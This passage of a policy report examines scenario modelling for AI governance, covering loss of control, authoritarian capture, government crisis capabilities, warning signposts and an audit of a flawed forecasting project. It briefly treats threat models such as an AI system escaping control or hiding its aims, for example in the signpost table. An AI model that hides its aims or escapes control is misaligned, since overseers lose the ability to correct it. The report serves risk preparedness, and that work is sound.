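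The failures that a box misses can matter a lot when they are of a different kind from those it contains. Suppose a central AI project fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures, 150 times through loss of control and 50 times through capture, when somebody uses the project to seize power. The algorithm finds a box of 150 runs in which AI is hard to align and a rival is close. The project loses control of its AI in 120 of them. The box's density of 80 per cent (120 of its 150 runs) and coverage of 60 per cent (120 of the 200 failures) look good, but it contains none of the capture failures. Officials who fixed the loss-of-control problem could believe they had dealt with most of the danger, even though the project would be just as easy to turn into a dictatorship.

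The analyst can avoid this by searching for each kind of failure separately. The runs that end in capture might have a simple description of their own, such as "nobody outside the project can dismiss its head". This works only if the model has a driver for accountability, which the published scenario sets described earlier lack.

AI policy has made little use of these tools so far. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* reports no known use of them in AI governance, and proposes software that would test policies against tens of thousands of futures. *Rebooting AI Governance* also recommends methods of this family. The LessWrong proposal warns that several think tanks might adapt the same basic model. They would then tend to make the same mistakes, and one would be less likely to have prepared for what the others missed.

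### What a government needs to be able to do

*Capability-based planning* identifies the abilities a government would need in many different crises, so that it doesn't prepare too narrowly for the most likely one. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, for example, but planners didn't anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* applies this to AI, and is probably the closest thing yet to a robust-decision study of AI policy. It lists 28 crisis scenarios and 65 government capabilities, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 capabilities, each once or twice. They judged whether each capability would help in a given scenario, whether a government could use it in time without preparation, whether anything could replace it, and what harm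 it might do to others.

They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule favours whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring, another counts only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, and another considers only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most of them. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions scored in 4 per cent of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems scored in 32 per cent.

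If more raters got similar results, governments could start with the capabilities that rank high under most rules, even before agreeing how cautious to be. Twelve of the 13 capabilities would need preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

The choice of scenarios again affects the advice. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American capability list were about terrorism, which skewed that list towards counter-terrorism. The AI study favours crises with a clear beginning, and none of its four classes covers stagnation, a surveillance state or gradual disempowerment. The ability to run a tax office without AI might be essential against gradual disempowerment but is unlikely to score well in a study of sudden crises.

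Authoritarian capture poses a different problem because part of the government may be the threat. An official who can shut down any data centre could stop a rogue AI, but could also disable the opposition's AI systems or a newspaper's website. The pilot's rating of harm to others may cover some of this risk. A further rating could measure how much the capability would help someone who was already trying to seize power. If that rating is high, the government might still need the capability, but it could require a judge's approval or divide control between two agencies.

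### Signposts that tell the pathways apart

A policy can also change as evidence arrives. A *signpost* is an observable sign, agreed in advance, that the world is moving along a particular pathway. A government might start with wide distribution and agree to limit the release of new models if tests show that they would help amateurs make biological weapons.

Sarma and colleagues recommend separating measures that are useful however fast AI develops, such as technical expertise in government, from those that make sense only on a short timeline. They suggest reassessing the second group when, for example, AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or when more than half of AI research is automated. They also recommend that security measures take effect as soon as somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs are lost, but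 the system that delivers it has to exist beforehand.

They advise using these signs to structure regular reviews rather than to trigger policy responses automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it.

Their indicators track AI progress, which helps a government judge how urgently to prepare but is little help in predicting which bad future is coming, because rapid progress could precede loss of control, capture or gradual disempowerment. To tell these apart, a government needs signs that are much more common on one pathway than on the others.

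Concentrated computing power is a poor sign for telling capture from loss of control. If it occurs on 80 per cent of pathways to capture and 70 per cent of pathways to loss of control, an analyst who thought the two equally likely would raise the chance of capture only from 50 to 53 per cent after seeing it. If a leader removes the officials who can inspect the most powerful AI on 60 per cent of pathways to capture and 10 per cent of pathways to loss of control, seeing that sign alone would raise the chance of capture from 50 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but a team could ask experts for estimates.

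The following signs are suggestions:

| Sign | Pathways it fits | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A few organisations own most computing power | Loss of control, capture, and also a well-run safety project | Whether anyone outside can overrule the owners |
| Tests find that an AI system hides its aims | Loss of control, or capture through a secret loyalty | Whether the hidden aims benefit a particular person |
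| Police buy AI that combines many kinds of personal data | Surveillance state, capture | Whether opposition groups still form and win elections |
| Governments tightly limit AI research | Stagnation, or a temporary pause that works | Whether the limits end when their conditions are met |
| Officials almost always accept AI advice | Gradual disempowerment, loss of control | Whether officials can do the work themselves, and what goals the AI has |

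Even a good signpost will give false alarms. Suppose a coup is under way in 2 per cent of the years a government examines, and a signpost appears in 90 per cent of those years and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 years, it appears in 18 with a coup and 98 without one, so only about one alarm in six is real. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed warnings let harm build up. The first response to an uncertain signpost should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, such as an outside audit, with stronger measures only if further signposts appear.

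Where everyone has reasons to keep information secret, a signpost may also appear only when it is already time to act, as *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* points out. Governments would then have to prepare for many futures that never happen. They can reduce this burden by requiring AI companies to report certain events, such as a sudden rise in the share of research done by AI.

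Organisations that agree on the warning signs also need to know who will respond to them. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority could then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans before a crisis, and an organisation that failed to act might forfeit a bond.

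In a capture scenario, the authority that keeps the registry may answer to the people seizing power. If a president dismisses the inspectors of the country's most powerful AI, an agency that reports only to that president is unlikely to warn anyone. The legislature and courts would need to receive the same information directly and have the legal power to act on it without the president's consent.

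## Checking a finished model

Most readers of a finished scenario study can't rerun it, and few will read its code. They can still check a lot with no more than a calculator, including whether the labels match the definitions and whether the totals follow from the inputs. Readers have no reason to trust the percentages in a study that fails these checks, and even a study that passes may be wrong about the future.

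### A specimen with visible workings

*AI Futures* is a web project that advertises 1.3 billion simulations of 64 scenarios. It has placeholders where the names of its authors and their institution should be. It is dated November 2024, but its rules allow evidence published in 2025. It is not suitable to cite as research, and is worth auditing only because it publishes enough of its inputs for readers to find the errors.

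The scenarios come from six either/or questions. A six-letter code records the answers in order, and each answer has its own probability:

| Position | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI progress | Fast (91.1%) | Slow (8.9%) |
| 2. AGI | Achieved (44.3%) | Not achieved (55.7%) |
| 3. Work | AI complements workers (25.1%) | AI displaces workers (74.9%) |
| 4. Safety | Solved (59.7%) | Failed (40.3%) |
| 5. Development | Distributed (22.1%) | Centralised (77.9%) |
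| 6. Government | Democratic (36.1%) | Authoritarian (63.9%) |

The sixth question covers the political regime, the driver missing from the British and European scenario sets.

### Labels that contradict the codes

The most likely scenario, with a reported probability of 11.59 per cent, is ABBABB. Its last letter stands for authoritarian rule, but *Appendix B*, the project's list of scenarios, calls the scenario "The Adaptive Integration Leader" and describes democratic institutions that adapt to AI. The second most likely scenario, AABABB, has the same error. Other codes end in M or P, which the project never defines.

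These mistakes change the main result. The project sorts its scenarios into three clusters: Adaptive Integration (42 per cent), in which democracies manage the transition well; Fragmented Disruption (31 per cent), in which crises lead to authoritarian rule; and Constrained Evolution (27 per cent), in which democracies slow AI down. The two mislabelled scenarios account for 20.8 of Adaptive Integration's 42 percentage points. Moving them to Fragmented Disruption would reduce Adaptive Integration to about 21 per cent and raise Fragmented Disruption to about 52 per cent, making authoritarian rule the most likely outcome.

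Some bad outcomes have no letter code. The project predicts that by 2040 about 70 per cent of people will live in surroundings managed by AI and give up freedom for comfort. That sounds like gradual disempowerment, but because it has no code, it can happen in futures that the project counts as successes.

### Totals that contradict the inputs

The two clusters described as democratic add up to 69 per cent, although the project gives democracy only a 36.1 per cent chance of surviving. *Chapter 14*, which presents the simulation results, reports an average of 36.1 per cent for democratic survival, the same as the input. The model's 22 causal links, such as the one from safe AI to confidence in democracy, therefore did not raise the average during the simulation.

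Slow progress has a similar problem. Every core scenario in Constrained Evolution begins with slow progress (B), which has an 8.9 per cent chance, yet the cluster gets 27 per cent. The causal links can't explain this either, because none of them affects AI progress.

Readers can work out roughly what the inputs imply by multiplying the chances for progress and government. Fast progress under democracy, for example, is 0.911 × 0.361, or 33 per cent. The project ran its own test without causal links, which should have given much the same answer:

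| Kind of future | Published result | Project's test without links | Multiplying the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, democratic | 42% | 20% | 33% |
| Fast progress, authoritarian | 31% | 45% | 58% |
| Slow progress | 27% | 35% | 9% |

The last column isn't a forecast, since its inputs are doubtful. Each question starts at 50 per cent, and each of 120 sources then moves the estimate according to the source's quality and relevance. Under the published formula, ten fully relevant sources would move the estimate from 50 to 94 per cent if each had a quality of 0.774, the average for sources that predict fast progress. Ten articles repeating one forecast would have the same effect as ten independent findings, so the percentages partly measure how many articles the project collected on each side.

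### What the simulation adds

A simulation should tell readers something that simple multiplication doesn't. For ABBABB, multiplying the six probabilities gives:

0.911 × 0.557 × 0.749 × 0.597 × 0.779 × 0.639 = 11.3%

The simulation gives 11.59 per cent, so it adds very little here. It makes much more difference to some other scenarios, and *Chapter 18*, on how the scenarios cluster, gives different figures again for three of these five:

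| Code and title | Product of the inputs | *Appendix B* | *Chapter 18* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBABB, Adaptive Integration Leader | 11.3% | 11.59% | 11.59% |
| AABABB, AGI-Accelerated Future | 9.0% | 9.21% | 9.21% |
| ABBBBB, Dystopian Slide | 7.6% | 3.98% | 6.54% |
| AABBBB, AGI Dystopia | 6.1% | 3.67% | 7.93% |
| BAABAA, Constrained Success | 0.03% | 3.45% | 6.89% |

A gap between the product and the simulated figure is not necessarily an error, because causal links are meant to make some combinations more likely and others less likely. In the Dystopian Slide, AI is narrow and a few organisations control it. In the model, both conditions make AI safer, so safety failures should be less common there than the overall rate of 40.3 per cent. If they happened about 21 per cent of the time, the probability of the Dystopian Slide would fall to roughly 4 per cent, as reported.

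But the Dystopian Slide and ABBABB differ only in the letter for safety. If safer AI explained the whole gap, the missing probability would have gone to ABBABB and raised it to about 15 per cent, but ABBABB hardly changed. In the model, safety failures, unemployment and centralisation also all encourage authoritarian rule, which should make the Dystopian Slide more likely. So something else must have lowered its probability. *Appendix A* claims full reproducibility, but the function that applies the causal links is empty in the printed code, so nobody outside the project can find out why the Dystopian Slide lost almost half its probability.

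The project says that 64 scenarios, 26 years, 5,000 runs and 4 versions of the model multiply to 1.33 billion simulations, but the product is 33 million. The larger number seems to come from counting 160 parameters in each run separately. 5,000 runs are already enough to estimate an 11 per cent chance to within about a percentage point. More runs would reduce that error but not the uncertainty in the inputs, which for the chance of AGI is stated as plus or minus 16.9 percentage points.

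### Claims of certainty

*Chapter 14* gives Adaptive Integration a 38 per cent chance in 2025, plus or minus 12 points, and a 42 per cent chance in 2050, plus or minus 1. It is odd for a forecast to be more certain about a more distant year. The project attributes this to societies becoming locked in to one future. Lock-in would stop a society from changing course later, but it wouldn't help anyone predict today which course that society will take.

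The project also tested six alternative methods. In two of them, Adaptive Integration was not the most probable cluster, although the project concluded that it always is. Its share ranged from 20 to 55 per cent, but the summary gives a range of 35 to 45.

Another headline claim, that only three futures exist, is weak because the analyst chose the number. The project used hierarchical clustering, which merges similar scenarios step by step until only one group is left. Stopping at a different step would just as easily have produced four futures or seven.

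### Do several scenarios improve judgement?

A model can pass all these checks and still leave its readers worse at judging the future. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether several scenarios make people less overconfident, as supporters of scenario work have long hoped.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes two early studies that reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence in forecasts. In a 1993 study by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, a sign of lower confidence. In a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of matters such as the world's population. Only the second study had a control group, but the students in the first knew more about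 what they were forecasting.

Phadnis and colleagues then tested experts on real decisions. At planning workshops for American transport agencies, managers, officials and other specialists judged whether to build particular roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert first worked through one scenario in a group and later heard how the investments had fared in the others. In one workshop, 69.5 per cent of the judgements changed, but average confidence barely rose, from 0.811 to 0.814. The study had no control group because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice.

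The direction of the changes matters more for AI. After working with a single scenario, experts became keener on investments that were useful in it and less keen on the others. After hearing several, they preferred more flexible ways of investing. An official who has studied only loss of control will probably come out of a workshop supporting whatever prevents it, including a merged AI project that makes authoritarian capture easier. Studying several scenarios may correct that bias, even if the official remains just as confident.

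Adding scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six products from charts of past sales. Students who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product had an average error of about 24 units, against 17 for students with only the charts. Those given scenarios seem to have believed whichever one matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. Nearly all students in every group underestimated how much demand could vary.

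This test was harsh because the sales figures were random noise around a fixed average of 125, so scenarios could only mislead the students. The students also had 20 weeks of past data, and no such record exists for AI takeovers. But readers of several AI scenarios could easily make the same mistake. After a month of news about job losses, they might believe the job-loss scenario and skim the one about a coup.

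Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues note that, in some studies, considering more than one future has lowered people's confidence. Their own research, as Goodwin and colleagues describe it, suggests that people may prefer optimistic scenarios and ignore pessimistic ones. People's response to a scenario can also depend on which others they see and in what order. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which seeing a second, opposite scenario changed what people forecast under the first. Someone who has just read about extinction might therefore find a surveillance state tolerable.

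The psychologist Philip Tetlock reports a further problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through many detailed scenarios, they gave too much probability to too many of them, so the total exceeded 100 per cent. Support theory predicts this effect. It was strongest among the experts whose openness to many points of view usually made them better forecasters.

Goodwin and colleagues call the earlier evidence mixed, which still seems fair. None of these experiments dealt with AI or lasting dystopias. They give some support for using several scenarios to compare policies, but much less for using them to improve forecasts.

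### How the British scenarios aged

AI changes so quickly that even a careful study can go out of date. The British government scenarios offer a rare chance to see how this happens, because the same office has published two editions using much the same method. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* came out in April 2025, but the team wrote it in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit and warned that parts might soon become dated.

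The Government Office for Science gives several reasons for the new edition of June 2026. In March 2024 the best AI systems could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes in half their attempts, and by February 2026 the length had risen to 12 hours. Weekly users of ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply, and American policy had moved away from safety towards growth.

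The office matched most of the new scenarios to old ones and explained the main changes:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change in score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 | This is now the lowest plausible level for 2030 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | It now represents a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to use AI |
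| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1 | It now includes themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI and describes misalignment more clearly |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth (new) | Not comparable | The old scenario overlapped with Knife's Edge |

The capability scale went out of date fastest. In 2023 its low end described AI that only answered requests under human oversight, but in 2026 a score of 1 means AI that carries out many digital workflows as well as people do. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn therefore describe very different technology, although both score 1. Some of Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 may come from the change of scale.

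Other changes corrected the design. Reviewers thought the old adoption axis mixed up how widely firms use AI with how AI affects jobs, so the office split it. It also added a hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance. The old safety score for Knife's Edge, 4 out of 5, was strange from the start because the system in that scenario might be impossible to evaluate.

The choice of drivers lasted much better. The office reviewed its five uncertainties, decided they still covered the main questions, and made only small adjustments. A department with old scenarios could therefore begin by redefining the ends of each axis and may not need to start over.

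But an update can leave a gap unfilled. Neither edition has a driver for accountability, and the second is more current but covers authoritarian capture and a surveillance state no better than the first. The second edition also needs checking, because its annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access to AI while the scenario itself has a 3.

More frequent updates would help. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) covers only the next 36 months. It shows the dates of its last update and last expert review, both 6 August 2026, so readers can at least see how old its judgements are. It uses AI to watch for relevant news, and experts check the results.

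### Eight questions to ask

1. **Who made the study, and when did they last revise it?** The date of the evidence matters more than the date of publication.
2. **Do the names match the definitions?** Choose a few scenarios, including the likeliest and the worst, and work out from the driver values what each should contain.
3. **Can one future count twice, or not at all?** Probabilities need outcomes that don't overlap and a residual class for everything else.
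4. **Do the totals follow from the inputs?** If a driver value has a 9 per cent chance, the futures that require it can't have a 27 per cent chance between them.
5. **What did the simulation change?** Compare it with simple multiplication and ask the modellers to explain the largest difference. If they can't, use neither number.
6. **Which assumption would reverse the advice?** Vary it as far as informed people disagree about it, and look at the individual results as well as the summary.
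7. **Which bad futures can't the model produce?** Try to describe a coup, an elected surveillance state and a slow loss of influence using only its drivers.
8. **What would count against it?** The modellers might test their method on past events, as the makers of *Polyscene* did, or name in advance a development that would make them withdraw a scenario.
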